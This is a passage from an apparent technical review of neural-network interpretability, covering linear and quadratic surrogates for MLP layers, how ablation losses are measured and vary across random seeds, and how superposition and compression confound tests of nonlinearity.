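Balogh also claims that some MLPs do harm, because gating lowered perplexity at 4 of the 23 layers in GPT-2 Medium and 11 of the 36 in GPT-2 Large. The largest improvements were 0.10% and 0.25%, respectively. Balogh tried four gate designs per layer, reported the best, and gave no error bars. At layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium, δ is 0.003 for the median token but above 0.45 for one token in twenty. With a spread that wide, chance alone could shift an average over the 12,000 test tokens by nearly 0.1%. Balogh also estimates that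 using all the gates together would save 21% of GPT-2 Medium's computation, but doesn't report the resulting perplexity.

A negative result from the same experiments is more convincing. The need for nonlinearity evidently isn't a fixed property of a word. The gates at first seemed to separate function words such as "the" from content words. Balogh then took 221 tokens with a high average δ at layer 12 and looked for them in other Wikipedia articles. Of the 149 that appeared often enough to test, only 47 still had a high δ, and the correlation between the two sets of averages was 0.04.

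### Retraining around the surrogates

Balogh then replaced several middle blocks of GPT-2 Medium with frozen surrogates and trained the rest of the network to adapt. In a small trial, with 50 training steps after each replacement, the model with five linear blocks had the same perplexity as the original. Balogh calls this "zero cost", but the original had received no extra training. A larger experiment on layers 10 to 13 included a control in which the original was also trained further.

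| Version of GPT-2 Medium | Change in perplexity on WikiText-103 |
|---|---|
| Four linear blocks, no further training | +17.9% |
| Four linear blocks, 2,000 training steps | −10.2% |
| Four linear blocks, training continued | −13.5% |
| All blocks intact, trained for comparison | −14.8% |
| Trained gates mixing surrogates and MLPs | −17.3% |

Most of the improvement comes from training on more Wikipedia text. The network with four linear blocks has about 1.5% higher perplexity than the control. Only the gated version beats the control, and it keeps the nonlinear MLPs, giving them on average 36% of the weight in each mixture. Its result therefore doesn't show that Balogh is right to call those MLPs "actively harmful". Each result also appears to come from one training run.

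Surrogates fitted to one kind of text can perform much worse on another. Before retraining, the four linear blocks raised perplexity by 17.9% on Wikipedia text but by 36.7% on fiction.

The experiments support a much weaker claim than the paper's title. They show that most of GPT-2's middle blocks can be replaced individually with linear ones with a performance drop of a few percent, and that four can be replaced together with a small drop after retraining. This is still striking, because most people assume these blocks have to be nonlinear.

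### Linear and quadratic approximations

Regression measures how much of a layer a linear map misses, but not what kind of function is missing. *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (Belrose and Rigg, 2025) derives formulas for the best linear map and the best quadratic map, which can also use squares and products of pairs of inputs.

They assume that the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution, a bell curve in many dimensions. Stein's lemma then gives the covariance between a hidden unit's output and the block's inputs. It equals the covariance between the unit's input and the block's inputs, multiplied by the average slope of σ. The slope of a ReLU is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off, so its average is the probability p that the unit is on. For an MLP with ReLUs, the weights of the best linear map are therefore

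W = W₂PW₁

where P is a diagonal matrix holding the value of p for each hidden unit. For the single unit with mean 0, p is 0.5, which is the slope of the best line found earlier.

To fit a quadratic, Belrose and Rigg add every product xᵢxⱼ to the inputs and fit a linear map from the longer list. The best quadratic for the same ReLU unit is 0.20 + 0.50x + 0.20x², which explains 97% of the variance, compared with 73% for the line. The gap is widest for multiplication. The best linear approximation to the product ab in the earlier examples explains none of the variance, while a quadratic is exact.

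Belrose and Rigg tracked this gap while training a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs to classify handwritten digits from MNIST. Between 500 and 1,000 training steps, the share of output variance that the linear approximation failed to explain began to rise steeply, and it kept rising until about step 4,000. The share that the quadratic approximation failed to explain stayed nearly constant over the same period. They call this a "quadratic phase", in which the network learns to use relationships between pairs of pixels. At the end of training, the quadratic approximation still explained over 95% of the variance.

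The widening of the gap is better evidence than its size at any one time. Even a single ReLU has a sizeable quadratic part, so a gap alone doesn't show that the network multiplies two particular features. The measurements also use artificial inputs, drawn from Gaussian distributions that imitate the ten digits. An image with 784 pixels has 307,720 squares and pairwise products of pixel values, too many for the exact quadratic formula, so Belrose and Rigg started from a simpler version and improved it by gradient descent.

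They also edited the test images to remove the directions that the linear approximation uses. Removing four directions reduced the network's accuracy to below 50%, and removing all ten brought it close to chance, though a person could still read the digits. Like the removal of Wz in the earlier example, this edit shows that the network depends on those directions, but not that it uses them linearly.

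The method has not yet been shown to work on transformers. Belrose and Rigg did not test one, and they consider anything beyond a quadratic infeasible for large layers because the number of coefficients grows so quickly.

### What a network uses and what its task needs

Like an ablation, a surrogate fitted to a trained network tests only what that network uses. Finding out what the task needs requires training networks under the constraint. If a constrained network does well, the task can be done under that constraint. If it does badly, either no such network can do the task or training failed to find one that can.

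An older study shows that the second explanation is a real possibility. In *Nonlinear Advantage*, Mehmeti-Göpel and Disselhoff (2023) replaced each ReLU in image classifiers with a function that leaves positive inputs unchanged and multiplies negative ones by α. This function is a ReLU when α = 0 and linear when α = 1. Each channel (a set of units that apply the same filter across the image) had its own α. A penalty pushed each α towards 1, and a channel became permanently linear once its α exceeded 0.99.

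They linearised trained networks in this way while the other weights continued to adapt, then trained new networks with the same channels linear from the start. The table gives test accuracy on two sets of small photographs, CIFAR-10 and the harder CIFAR-100. ResNet-56 and PyramidNet-110 are deep image networks. Shortcuts are connections that let information skip layers.

| Images | Network | Original | Linearised after training | Linear channels from the start |
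|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-56 | 92.7% | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-56 without shortcuts | 84.8% | 81.3% | 81.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet-110 | 94.7% | 91.5% | 91.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-56 | 69.9% | 68.3% | 66.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-56 without shortcuts | 56.7% | 54.8% | 45.3% |

The last row has the largest difference. Networks with these linear channels can reach 54.8%, but training from scratch reached only 45.3%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points over five runs. Someone who saw only the networks trained from scratch would greatly overestimate how much nonlinearity the task needs.

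In a further experiment, Mehmeti-Göpel and Disselhoff linearised about 80% of the channels at different points in training. The final network was better the later they did this, and the timing mattered most in the first 15 epochs (passes through the training data). They concluded that much of a network's nonlinearity helps training early on and is largely unused afterwards.

Making channels linear does less harm when the choice of channels is learned during training. In *Exploring Linear Feature Disentanglement for Neural Networks* (2022), He, Li and colleagues trained masks that let some channels skip the activation function at certain layers. With masks in the last stage of a ResNet-56, accuracy was 93.28% on CIFAR-10 and 70.65% on CIFAR-100, compared with 93.07% and 70.73% without them.

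### How many nonlinear units a task needs

Recurrent networks are a good test case because they update their state with the same operation at every step of a sequence. *Resurrecting Recurrent Neural Networks for Long Sequences* (2023) reported that removing the nonlinearity from this update improved accuracy on most tasks in Long Range Arena, a benchmark for long sequences. The networks still had nonlinear layers between the recurrent ones.

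Brenner and Koppe (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Roles of Nonlinearity in Sequence Modeling Using Almost-Linear RNNs*, varied the number of nonlinear units directly. Their network updates a state z of M numbers from its previous value and the current input s:

zₜ = Azₜ₋₁ + WΦ(zₜ₋₁) + Csₜ + c

Φ applies a ReLU to P of the M numbers and leaves the others unchanged, so P = 0 gives a linear network and P = M a fully nonlinear one. The readout is a linear function of the state, so it can't supply missing nonlinearity. Since each ReLU is either on or off, the P units divide the possible states into 2ᴾ regions, and the update is linear within each region. A researcher can see when the network uses its nonlinearity by tracking which region the state is in.

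| Task | Linear network | With ReLU units | What the units do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the sentiment of film reviews | About as good as with P = 100 | No significant gain | Very little |
| Recognise digits pixel by pixel | Slightly worse | Best at intermediate P | Adjust how evidence for each digit accumulates |
| Repeat eight symbols after 200 steps | Above chance, but unreliable | Often perfect with P = 1 | Switch between storage and recall |
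| Add the two marked numbers in a sequence | Fails | Far lower error with P = 1 | Let only the marked numbers count |
| Follow a rule given by an earlier cue | At chance | Near perfect with P = 1 | Send each rule to its own region |
| Perform 11 cognitive tasks | Solves 2 | P = 1 improves nearly all | Share one switch among several tasks |

In most of these tasks, a linear process stores or accumulates information, and a few nonlinear units switch it between modes. The sentiment result, however, depends on the inputs, because the network received pretrained word vectors in which "good" and "bad" were already far apart, so it only had to add up the evidence.

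More nonlinear units often made performance worse. On the symbol task, fully nonlinear networks did worst, and their losses were irregular during training. On the addition task, their units often became effectively linear because the units' average input moved far from zero, as in the earlier ReLU example with mean 3. The best P also depended on the amount of data. With 20 examples for each of the 11 cognitive tasks, networks with one to eight nonlinear units did best, but with 500 examples the fully nonlinear networks did. The best P therefore reflects how easily a network learns a task as well as what the task requires.

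Only the addition task has a proof that linear networks must fail. Their output is a weighted sum of all the inputs, so a number's effect can't depend on whether it is marked. Linear networks could in principle solve the symbol task, and Brenner and Koppe attribute the networks' failure there to the fragility of a linear solution.

### Nonlinear layers with linear features, and the reverse

The addition task also shows why an expensive layer is not evidence of a nonlinear feature. Let u be a number between 0 and 1, and let m be 1 if it is marked and 0 if not. One ReLU unit is enough to select the marked numbers:

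ReLU(u + m − 1) = u if m = 1, and 0 if m = 0

A linear unit can then add the results. The layer requires its ReLU, even though u, m and the running total can each have their own direction.

Conversely, a layer can be linear while the network depends on a nonlinear feature. If points lie on two rings and a layer rotates the plane, a linear surrogate can replace that layer perfectly, and the next layer can still compute the radius. *Universality of Linear Recurrences Followed by Non-linear Projections* (2023) proves more generally that a linear recurrent layer can keep a complete record of the sequence so far, from which a nonlinear layer can compute nearly any well-behaved function of that sequence.

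Brenner and Koppe found a similar division of labour on SCAN, where the task is to translate commands such as "run left after walk right" into sequences of actions. One recurrent network encoded the command and another decoded it. A linear encoder reached up to 99% accuracy when the decoder was nonlinear enough, but a linear decoder stayed below 80% with any encoder. Even the linear encoder placed commands in many different regions of the decoder's state space. Testing the encoder alone would not have shown how the decoder used its output.

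A surrogate can also succeed by relying on information that the original layer did not use. In the earlier example, the network receives (a, b, ab) but recomputes the product from a and b. The third entry predicts the output perfectly, so a surrogate fitted by regression copies it. Replacing the layer then leaves the network's output unchanged, even though the layer performed a nonlinear operation.

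Combining the surrogate with the removal of the nonlinear part g(z) separates most of these cases:

| Layer's input | What the layer does | Loss with a linear surrogate | Loss without g |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a, b) | Computes ab | Yes | No |
| (a, b, ab) | Reads the third entry | No | Yes |
| (a, b, ab) | Recomputes ab from a and b | No | No |
| A point on one of two rings | Computes the radius | Yes | Yes |

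The result for the rings assumes that the listed features include the angle as well as the radius.

A transformer with linear MLP blocks is still nonlinear, because attention and normalisation remain. Balogh's surrogates take their input after normalisation, which can itself encode a point's distance from a centre. For example, if a vector holds a constant 1 beside a point at radius r, dividing the vector by its length turns the 1 into 1/√(1 + r²), and a linear surrogate can read the radius from that.

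## Measuring the loss across random seeds

Ablation, erasure and linear surrogates all measure how much worse the network performs. The results so far use accuracy, AUC, logits, squared error and perplexity, and many are from a single trained network. Before comparing them, we need to know what each unit measures and how much a result would change if we retrained the network.

### Units of ablation cost

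Accuracy counts right answers without measuring the model's confidence in them. Suppose a model gives the correct next word a probability of 0.9, and an ablation lowers this to 0.6. The word is still the model's first choice, so accuracy doesn't change. But cross-entropy, the loss that language models are trained to reduce, rises from 0.11 to 0.51. It equals −log p, where p is the probability of the correct word. Accuracy can also change when cross-entropy barely does. In a choice between two words, a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 turns a right answer into a wrong one, but raises cross-entropy by only 0.04.

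Perplexity is e raised to the average cross-entropy, so a given percentage rise in perplexity always corresponds to the same increase in cross-entropy. The smallest increase Balogh found for a layer of GPT-2 Medium was 1.6%, or 0.016 in cross-entropy, and the increase for the first layer of Pythia-2.8B was 513%, or 1.81. Both measures average over words, so a cross-entropy increase of 0.02 could mean 0.02 on every word or 2 on one word in a hundred. A feature that matters only for rare inputs would produce the second pattern, so it helps to measure the increase separately on inputs where the feature should matter.

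Many studies report the fraction of the loss recovered instead:

fraction recovered = (L_baseline − L_edited) / (L_baseline − L_intact)

L_intact is the loss of the unedited model, L_edited the loss after the edit, and L_baseline the loss after replacing the whole layer's activations with something uninformative. In an invented model, an edit raises the loss from 3.0 to 3.5. The score then depends heavily on the baseline:

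| What replaces the layer in the baseline | Baseline loss | Fraction recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 13.0 | 95% |
| The average activation vector | 5.0 | 75% |
| The best constant vector | 4.0 | 50% |

Zero ablation makes the edit look almost harmless because the baseline loss is so high. A model that gave each of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens the same probability would have a loss of 10.8, so a baseline of 13 is worse than random guessing. Definitions of "loss recovered" also differ. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the increase in loss after the edit divided by the increase after zero ablation. Taken literally, that is the fraction lost, which would be 5% in the first row.

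Ratios also become unstable when the denominator is small. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, studied this problem in circuit discovery, the search for the few connections in a network that carry out a task. They divide the circuit's response to a change of input by the full model's response, and call the distance of this ratio from 1 the circuit's unfaithfulness. If the full model's response is 0.50 and the circuit's is 0.45, unfaithfulness is 0.1. If the full model's response is 0.01 and the circuit's is 0.06, the gap is still 0.05 but unfaithfulness is 5. They found that extremely poor scores on single inputs often come from a weak response by the full model rather than a defect in the circuit. Averaging the losses over inputs and then dividing once is safer than averaging the ratios for each input.

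We can sensibly divide the loss from removing the nonlinear part g by the loss from removing both g and the linear part Wz. In the earlier network that averages two routes to ab, removing g alone causes a loss of 0.25, which is 20% of the 1.25 from removing both.

A fourth unit is the training compute that would buy the same loss. It needs a scaling curve, which gives the loss of a model as a function of its training compute. Suppose the curve for the invented model is

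L = 1.7 + 1.3·r^(−0.15)

where r is compute as a multiple of what the intact model used. At r = 1 the loss is 3.0. A loss of 3.5 corresponds to r = 0.11, so the edited model performs like one trained with 11% of the compute, although the zero baseline gave it 95%. For a stronger model on the same curve, with an intact loss of 2.2, an increase of 0.5 would be equivalent to losing 99% of its compute. With a zero baseline of 13, the fraction recovered would again be 95%.

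Expressing the loss increase as compute gives the best sense of scale for language models, but it requires a curve fitted to models of the same design trained on the same data, which most small networks lack. An edited model may also have lost one ability entirely and kept the others, unlike any smaller model with the same average loss. The increase in cross-entropy is the most useful measure to report, together with the intact and baseline losses, because readers can calculate the other units from them.

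### Three sources of variation

In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) trained 25 copies of BERT with different seeds, which changed the initial weights and the order of the training text. They distinguish three sources of randomness in a result: the seed for this training, the seed for any later training on a specific task, and the choice of test examples. In an ablation study, the second is the seed used to fit the probe, the surrogate or the estimate of g.

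With N networks, K fits in each and n test inputs, the variance of the average cost is roughly

σ²_network / N + σ²_fit / (N·K) + σ²_test / n

Fitting ten probes on one network reduces only the middle term, the variation between fits. For example, suppose the true loss has a standard deviation of 0.10 between networks and 0.03 between fits in the same network, and ignore the test sample. The mean of ten fits in one network would appear to have a standard error of 0.03/√10, or about 0.01. As an estimate of the average over networks, its standard error is about 0.10, because all ten fits share that network's deviation from the average. Ten networks with one fit each would give a standard error of 0.033. The ten probes on the puzzle network were all fitted to the same network, so the spread of their results doesn't include the variation between networks.

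The third source can be larger than it looks. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, studied circuit discovery in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They redrew the inputs 100 times and varied the wording, the type of intervention and the settings of the method. Even the exact effect of replacing one connection varied widely from input to input, and small changes in data or settings often produced very different circuits. Some of the variation between circuits comes from the cut-off for including a connection, since a small change in a score can move a connection across it.

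The cut-off doesn't explain all the variation between circuits. Wu and colleagues took 1,000 sentences that test whether GPT-2 small makes verbs agree with their subjects, and found a circuit for each sentence. The templates fell into two groups, with circuits overlapping substantially within each group and hardly at all between them. The same groups appeared when the researchers compared the full ranking of connections, which uses no cut-off. The increase in loss from an ablation measured on one template may therefore not hold for another. If the test set contains several templates, the researcher should resample whole templates as well as sentences.

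Neither study trained a network again, so their variation comes on top of any variation between training runs.

### Pairing and resampling

The intact and ablated versions of a network share its weights, so the researcher can compare them directly by subtracting the intact loss from the ablated loss for each network on each test input. Taking this difference, d, largely cancels out variation in how good the networks are and how hard the inputs are.

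Sellam and colleagues show how much it helps to compare each network with itself. They studied models that decide whom a pronoun refers to, and measured gender bias as the correlation between a model's preferences for 60 occupations and the share of women in those jobs. Across the 25 networks, accuracy varied little (62.6 ± 1.2%), but the correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7. The researchers then trained each network further on text with the pronouns swapped. The new correlations ranged from 0.0 to 0.4, which overlaps the old range, but the correlation fell in most networks. The paired analysis gave an average fall of 0.162 (p = 0.001).

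To put an interval around such an average, they propose the Multi-Bootstrap, which redraws both networks and test examples from those already collected. Applied to the removal of g, with several fits nested inside each network, it has six steps:

1. Train N networks that differ only in their seed.
2. In each network, estimate g several times, with a different fitting seed each time and on inputs outside the test set.
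3. Record d for every network, fit and test input.
4. Draw N networks at random with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all. For each one drawn, average over all its fits.
5. Draw n test inputs with replacement, and use the same inputs for every network.
6. Calculate the average of d, then repeat steps 4 and 5 about 1,000 times. The middle 95% of these averages is the interval.

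The same draws should also apply to the control edit, so that the researcher can compare the two costs.

Skipping step 4 or step 5 makes the result look more certain than it is. Sellam and colleagues trained another 25 networks on swapped text from the beginning. Their average correlation was 0.064 lower than that of the networks that had received swapped text only at the end. The p-value was 0.132 when they redrew both networks and occupations, 0.053 when they redrew only occupations, and 0.005 when they redrew only networks.

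### One network in five

The method works well when there are many networks, and most ablation studies have few. Suppose that removing g from five networks raises their losses by these invented amounts:

0.02, 0.03, 0.02, 0.41, 0.03

One of the five networks relies on g, and the other four barely use it, if at all. The mean effect of removing g is 0.102, with a standard deviation of 0.172 and a 95% t-interval from about −0.11 to 0.32. Someone who reported only these figures would probably conclude that the effect is small and uncertain, but no single network has an effect near 0.102. The median, 0.03, describes the four networks well but not the fifth.

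Bootstrapping doesn't make the mean a reliable summary. A third of the draws omit the fourth network, and the resulting interval for the mean is about 0.02 to 0.26. Unlike the t-interval, it excludes zero, but only because all five values are positive. These data don't have the roughly bell-shaped variation needed for the t-interval, or enough networks to represent the range, as the bootstrap requires.

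With so few networks, the researcher should report all five loss increases and then investigate the fourth network. Its increase of 0.41 could be an artefact of a poor estimate of g, which a second fit would check. The network could also have trained badly, which its intact loss would check, or any edit of that size might damage it, which the control edit would check. If the increase holds up, the task doesn't require much from g, since four networks do nearly as well without it, but this training procedure sometimes produces a network that depends on it.

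How often it does so is still almost unknown, because a result of one network out of five is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.5% to 72%. If the true rate were 20%, a study of five networks would have a 33% chance of finding no such network, and a study would need 14 networks to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

### An ablation with two runs

Mohseni, Duffield and Wong (2026) probably report a result of this form in *Revisiting Neural Processes via Fourier Transform and Volterra Series*. They studied neural processes, which are networks that predict a whole curve from a few of its points. To check that their test problems were not too easy, they replaced the activation functions in several models with the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. Their main results average five training runs, but the ablations use only two.

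On sawtooth-shaped curves, SFConvCNP normally has an error of 0.06, while a model that ignores the points and always predicts the overall average has an error of 0.34. Without activation functions, SFConvCNP's error was 0.22 ± 0.17. If 0.17 is the sample standard deviation of two runs, their errors must have been about 0.10 and 0.34. The log-likelihood of the true values, which the study also reports, supports this. It averaged −0.04 without activation functions, so if the worse run matched the −0.87 of the model that predicts the average, the better run reached about 0.79. That fits an error of 0.10, because other models in the main results with errors of 0.08 and 0.13 had log-likelihoods of 1.00 and 0.60.

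One run nearly solved the problem without activation functions and the other learned nothing, so the average of 0.22 describes neither. We learn much more about what the task needs from the successful run, because the other may have failed due to problems in training. Mohseni and colleagues take the ablations as evidence that the problems need an expressive nonlinear mapping, though they accept that training difficulties may explain part of the damage. For SFConvCNP on the sawtooth, training difficulties may explain most of it.

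Two runs are too few for a meaningful error bar. The 95% t-interval for this mean is 0.22 ± 1.5, which extends below zero even though the error can't be negative. Several other ablated models have a reported spread of ±0.00, which means only that their two runs agreed to two decimal places.

### Estimating the nonlinear part in every network

Step 2 of the bootstrap estimates g separately in each network, because two networks can store the same information in different places. Reordering a layer's units, along with the weights applied to them, doesn't change the network's output, and training doesn't favour any particular order.

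Suppose one network has the layer (a, b, ab) and reads the product from the third entry, and a second has the layer (ab, a, b) and reads it from the first. In the first network, g is (0, 0, ab). Subtracting this from the second network's vector gives (ab, a, b − ab), which changes b but leaves the product intact. The output is still correct, so the researcher would wrongly conclude that the second network doesn't use g. The correct g for the second network is (ab, 0, 0), and subtracting it makes the output wrong.

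Real networks can also differ by rotations, in the shape of their nonlinear part, or in whether they have one. The constant b, the matrix W, the control edit and any probes, erasers or surrogates therefore need refitting for each network too. The list of features z, the number of inputs and the fitting method should stay the same, because otherwise a difference between networks could come from the analysis.

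### Equal performance with different representations

These measurements matter even when the networks perform equally well. The three networks in the earlier worked example all compute ab without error, but they depend on g to very different degrees. Among real networks, the MultiBERTs had nearly equal accuracy but large differences in what they had learned about gender and occupation.

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides the largest relevant set of language models that generate text. It trained Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, so that each size has ten seeds. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions was mostly consistent across the seeds of each size. The paper used Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, to measure whether the models also gave the same answers. By the end of training, κ was about 0.5.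 On questions with four options, two models would agree a quarter of the time by chance, so a κ of 0.5 means they give the same answer on about 62% of questions. Models this small guess at many questions, which lowers agreement, so the figure doesn't show that they reason differently.

Two of the ten seeds at 410 million parameters were outliers, with sudden spikes in training loss and lower final accuracy. A researcher who picked one of these ten models at random would have had a one in five chance of studying an outlier.

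Van der Wal and colleagues also report that representations remain similar across seeds, but their evidence doesn't make repeated ablations unnecessary. They found that linear probes for seven properties, such as part of speech and sentiment, do about equally well in every seed. This shows that a linear probe can recover similar information from every seed, but the networks could still arrange that information differently, and a linear probe can't detect a difference in nonlinear codes. They measured the angles between probes' directions at successive stages of the same training run, but not between seeds.

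None of these studies removed a nonlinear part from several networks, so we still don't know how much the resulting increase in loss varies between language models trained with different random seeds.

### Untrained networks as baselines

Even an untrained network has a nonlinear part. Let a and b be +1 or −1, and let a unit with arbitrary weights compute

ReLU(a + b) = ½(1 + a + b + ab)

The unit contains the product ab although nobody trained it to multiply, and a third of its variance is nonlinear in a and b. A researcher who finds the same fraction in a trained layer should therefore measure it in an untrained copy before attributing it to training. Probe accuracy needs the same comparison. Van der Wal and colleagues score their probes' efficiency relative to probes on the same models before the first training step.

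Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A language model then explained a sample of the autoencoders' directions and used each explanation to predict where the direction was active. In the largest model, these predictions were about as accurate for the random copies as for the trained model, but in the smallest models they were less accurate for the random copies. When the researchers fed the trained model random noise in place of words, the predictions scored near chance, so the method does need some structure in its input.

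The one remaining difference was that later layers of the trained models had more directions that responded to many tokens, while directions in the random copies tended to respond to only one or a few at every depth. Averaging a score over all directions can hide this difference. The choice of random network also matters. Copies whose weights matched the trained model's in mean and variance behaved more like the trained model than the same model before training did, perhaps because training changes the size of the weights.

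Untrained networks are a poor baseline for the increase in loss from ablation, because a random network predicts so badly that editing its activations changes the loss very little. Heap and colleagues make this point about loss recovered. A researcher could instead freeze one untrained layer and train only the layers after it. The increase in loss from removing g would then show how much a network can gain from products that arose by chance.

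## How a network's own compression confounds the test

A layer with few dimensions may have to pack several features together, and the packed code can be nonlinear even if everything the network later does with those features is linear. Suppose the next layer unpacks the features into separate directions before using them. Removing the nonlinear part g(z) then destroys stored information, so performance falls no matter how simple the later computation is. The drop in performance alone can't distinguish this network from one whose computation needs the nonlinear form.

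### Two features on one axis

Let s be −1 or +1 and let m be 0 or 1, with all four combinations equally likely. The task is to output s and m separately, but one layer on the way has a single dimension, and it stores them as

h = s(1 + m)

The sign of h gives s and its size gives m, much as country shared the food axis in the puzzle network.

| s | m | h | Linear fit, 1.5s | Nonlinear part, g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
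| −1 | 1 | −2 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| −1 | 0 | −1 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| +1 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| +1 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The linear fit gives m no weight, because changing m from 0 to 1 raises h when s is +1 and lowers it when s is −1. The linear fit accounts for 2.25 of the 2.5 variance in h, or 90%.

The next layer can unpack both features with ReLUs:

m = ReLU(h) + ReLU(−h) − 1

s = ReLU(h + 1) − ReLU(h − 1) − 1

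Each feature now has its own direction, and the rest of the network can be linear. If a researcher subtracts g, h becomes 1.5 or −1.5. The formula for s still gives the right answer, but the formula for m gives 0.5 for every input, so the network has lost m completely, although g accounted for only 10% of the variance.

Widening only this layer to two dimensions lets it store h = (s, m). The task is the same, but g is then zero, so ablating it has no effect.

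The share of variance in g can be much smaller than this and still matter. For example, the code from the first section, t = (⌊10x⌋ + y)/10, packs two numbers into one, with x and y spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best linear fit to x and y explains 99% of the variance of t. Subtracting the remaining 1% turns the steps in x into a smooth slope. x can still be read to within about 0.1, but y is almost unreadable because the digits that held it now also contain the later digits of x.

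A network can't compute the jumps in this code exactly, but it can approximate them with steep slopes. Elhage and colleagues argue that researchers could study the packing and unpacking like any other circuit. They think nonlinear compression would be a fundamental problem for interpretability only if a network did complex computation without ever unpacking the compressed features, and they suspect this is unlikely.

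A narrow layer could instead store the same two features with a linear code, h = s + m − ½, which takes the values −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. Because this code is linear in both features, g is zero and removing it has no effect. The nearest values are still 1 apart, and the four values cover a shorter range. But m is harder to unpack. It goes 0, 1, 0, 1 as h increases, so the next layer has to construct a zigzag with two bends. With s(1 + m) the order is 1, 0, 0, 1, which takes only one bend. The effect of ablating g therefore depends on which code training happens to find, even though both codes pack the same features into the same dimension and both need a nonlinear operation to unpack them.

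### Superposition and interference

The linear version of this code is a small example of superposition, in which a layer stores more linear features than it has dimensions, along overlapping directions. Superposition works best when features are sparse, meaning each is absent from most inputs.

Elhage and colleagues studied it in a network that compresses a list of features x into a shorter vector h = Wx, then rebuilds the list as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). Reading feature i along its own direction Wᵢ gives

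Wᵢ·h = xᵢ‖Wᵢ‖² + Σⱼ xⱼ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ), summed over all other features j

The sum is interference, the contribution of other features whose directions overlap with Wᵢ.

A network can store two features that are never negative in one dimension by giving them opposite directions, so that h = x₁ − x₂. If only the first is present, ReLU(h) returns its value, and if only the second is present, ReLU(−h) does. If both are present with equal values, h is zero and both values are lost. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), reports that a linear reader leaves at least half the variance of each feature unexplained, whereas the share that a reader with a ReLU leaves unexplained shrinks towards zero as the features become sparser.

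When Elhage and colleagues trained the network to store five features in two dimensions, with each feature present 5% of the time, the five directions formed a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart and overlap by 0.31, and the others are 144° apart and overlap by −0.81. If only one feature is present, with value 1, its own reading is 1 and the other features' readings equal their overlaps with it. The ReLU removes the negative readings, and a bias of about −0.31 removes the small positive ones. The bias also lowers the present feature's reading, but the network can make up for this by lengthening its vectors.

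The scheme fails when two features that aren't neighbours are present together. Each reads only 0.19, so the bias removes both, but it doesn't remove the absent feature between them, which reads 0.62. The average error stays low because two or more of the five features are present on only about 2% of inputs.

If the researcher lists all five features, this layer has no nonlinear part, since h is a sum of scaled directions, so removing g doesn't hurt performance. Replacing the next layer with a linear surrogate hurts performance a lot, because the ReLU and bias were filtering out the interference. Both results are correct, and they differ because the tests measure different things.

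### How many features a linear reader can recover

In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) separate two claims that researchers often treat as one. Linear representation means the layer's activations are a sum of fixed directions, each scaled by its feature's value. Linear accessibility means a weighted sum of those activations recovers each feature's value to within some error ε. Garg et al. ask how many dimensions d a layer needs to store n features when at most k are present at once.

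If the reader may be nonlinear, an older result from compressed sensing (the recovery of sparse signals from few measurements) shows that d of the order of k·log(n/k) is enough. The reader searches for the feature values with the smallest total size that would produce h. If the reader must be linear, Garg and colleagues prove that d must be at least of the order of

(k²/log k) · log(n/k)

and that k²·log n is enough. So with ten times as many features present at once, a nonlinear reader needs roughly ten times as many dimensions, while a linear reader needs close to a hundred times as many. In both cases the total number of features enters only through a logarithm, so a layer can store a huge number of features as long as few are present together.

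The square comes from interference, where a linear reader picks up a little of every other feature that is present. To keep the total interference below ε, each overlap has to be below about ε/k. Random directions in d dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√d, so d has to be on the order of (k/ε)². The lower bound shows that no arrangement of directions does much better.

Garg and colleagues also show that giving each linear reader a bias and a ReLU doesn't help much. If ReLU(w·h + c) is positive exactly when a feature is present, then w·h is higher on every input with the feature than on any input without it, so a linear reader with a threshold would do as well. The ReLU helped a great deal in the example with opposite directions because that example used explained variance, an average in which rare failures hardly count. Garg and colleagues instead require the reader to handle every combination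 of up to k features.

A layer can therefore be wide enough to store its features linearly but too narrow for linear readers to recover them all. Later layers would then need a more elaborate nonlinear operation to unpack the features, and that need would not indicate how complicated the task is. Garg and colleagues leave open how much a two-layer reader could recover, and when a linear reader can recover features from a nonlinear code. The code h = z·u + z²·v from the first section is one case where a linear reader can.

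### An apparent case of computing in superposition

Computing with features takes more room than storing them. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit prove that for a broad class of problems, including logical operations on pairs of features, computing n features takes at least on the order of √(n·log n) neurons. If n grows a hundredfold, this minimum grows more than tenfold. Storing the same hundredfold increase takes only a fixed number of extra dimensions, provided that no more features are present at once and they can be read out nonlinearly.

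Elhage and colleagues found signs that small networks can nevertheless compute in superposition. They trained a network with 40 neurons to output the absolute values of 100 inputs. Each absolute value takes two neurons to compute, so the network could compute only 20 of them separately. When the inputs were sparse enough, the trained network spread its neurons over more than 20 features. They couldn't use the loss to measure how much this helped, because making the inputs sparser also changes the task.

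In 2025, Braun and colleagues introduced a toy model of "compressed computation" that seemed to show such a gain. It had 50 neurons and appeared to compute the ReLUs of 100 sparse inputs, each between −1 and 1. The obvious strategy is to compute 50 of the ReLUs exactly and output zero for the rest. Each neglected ReLU has an average squared error of 1/6 when its input is present, so the average over all 100 is 0.0833. The trained model had a lower error, which suggested that it was sharing neurons between functions.

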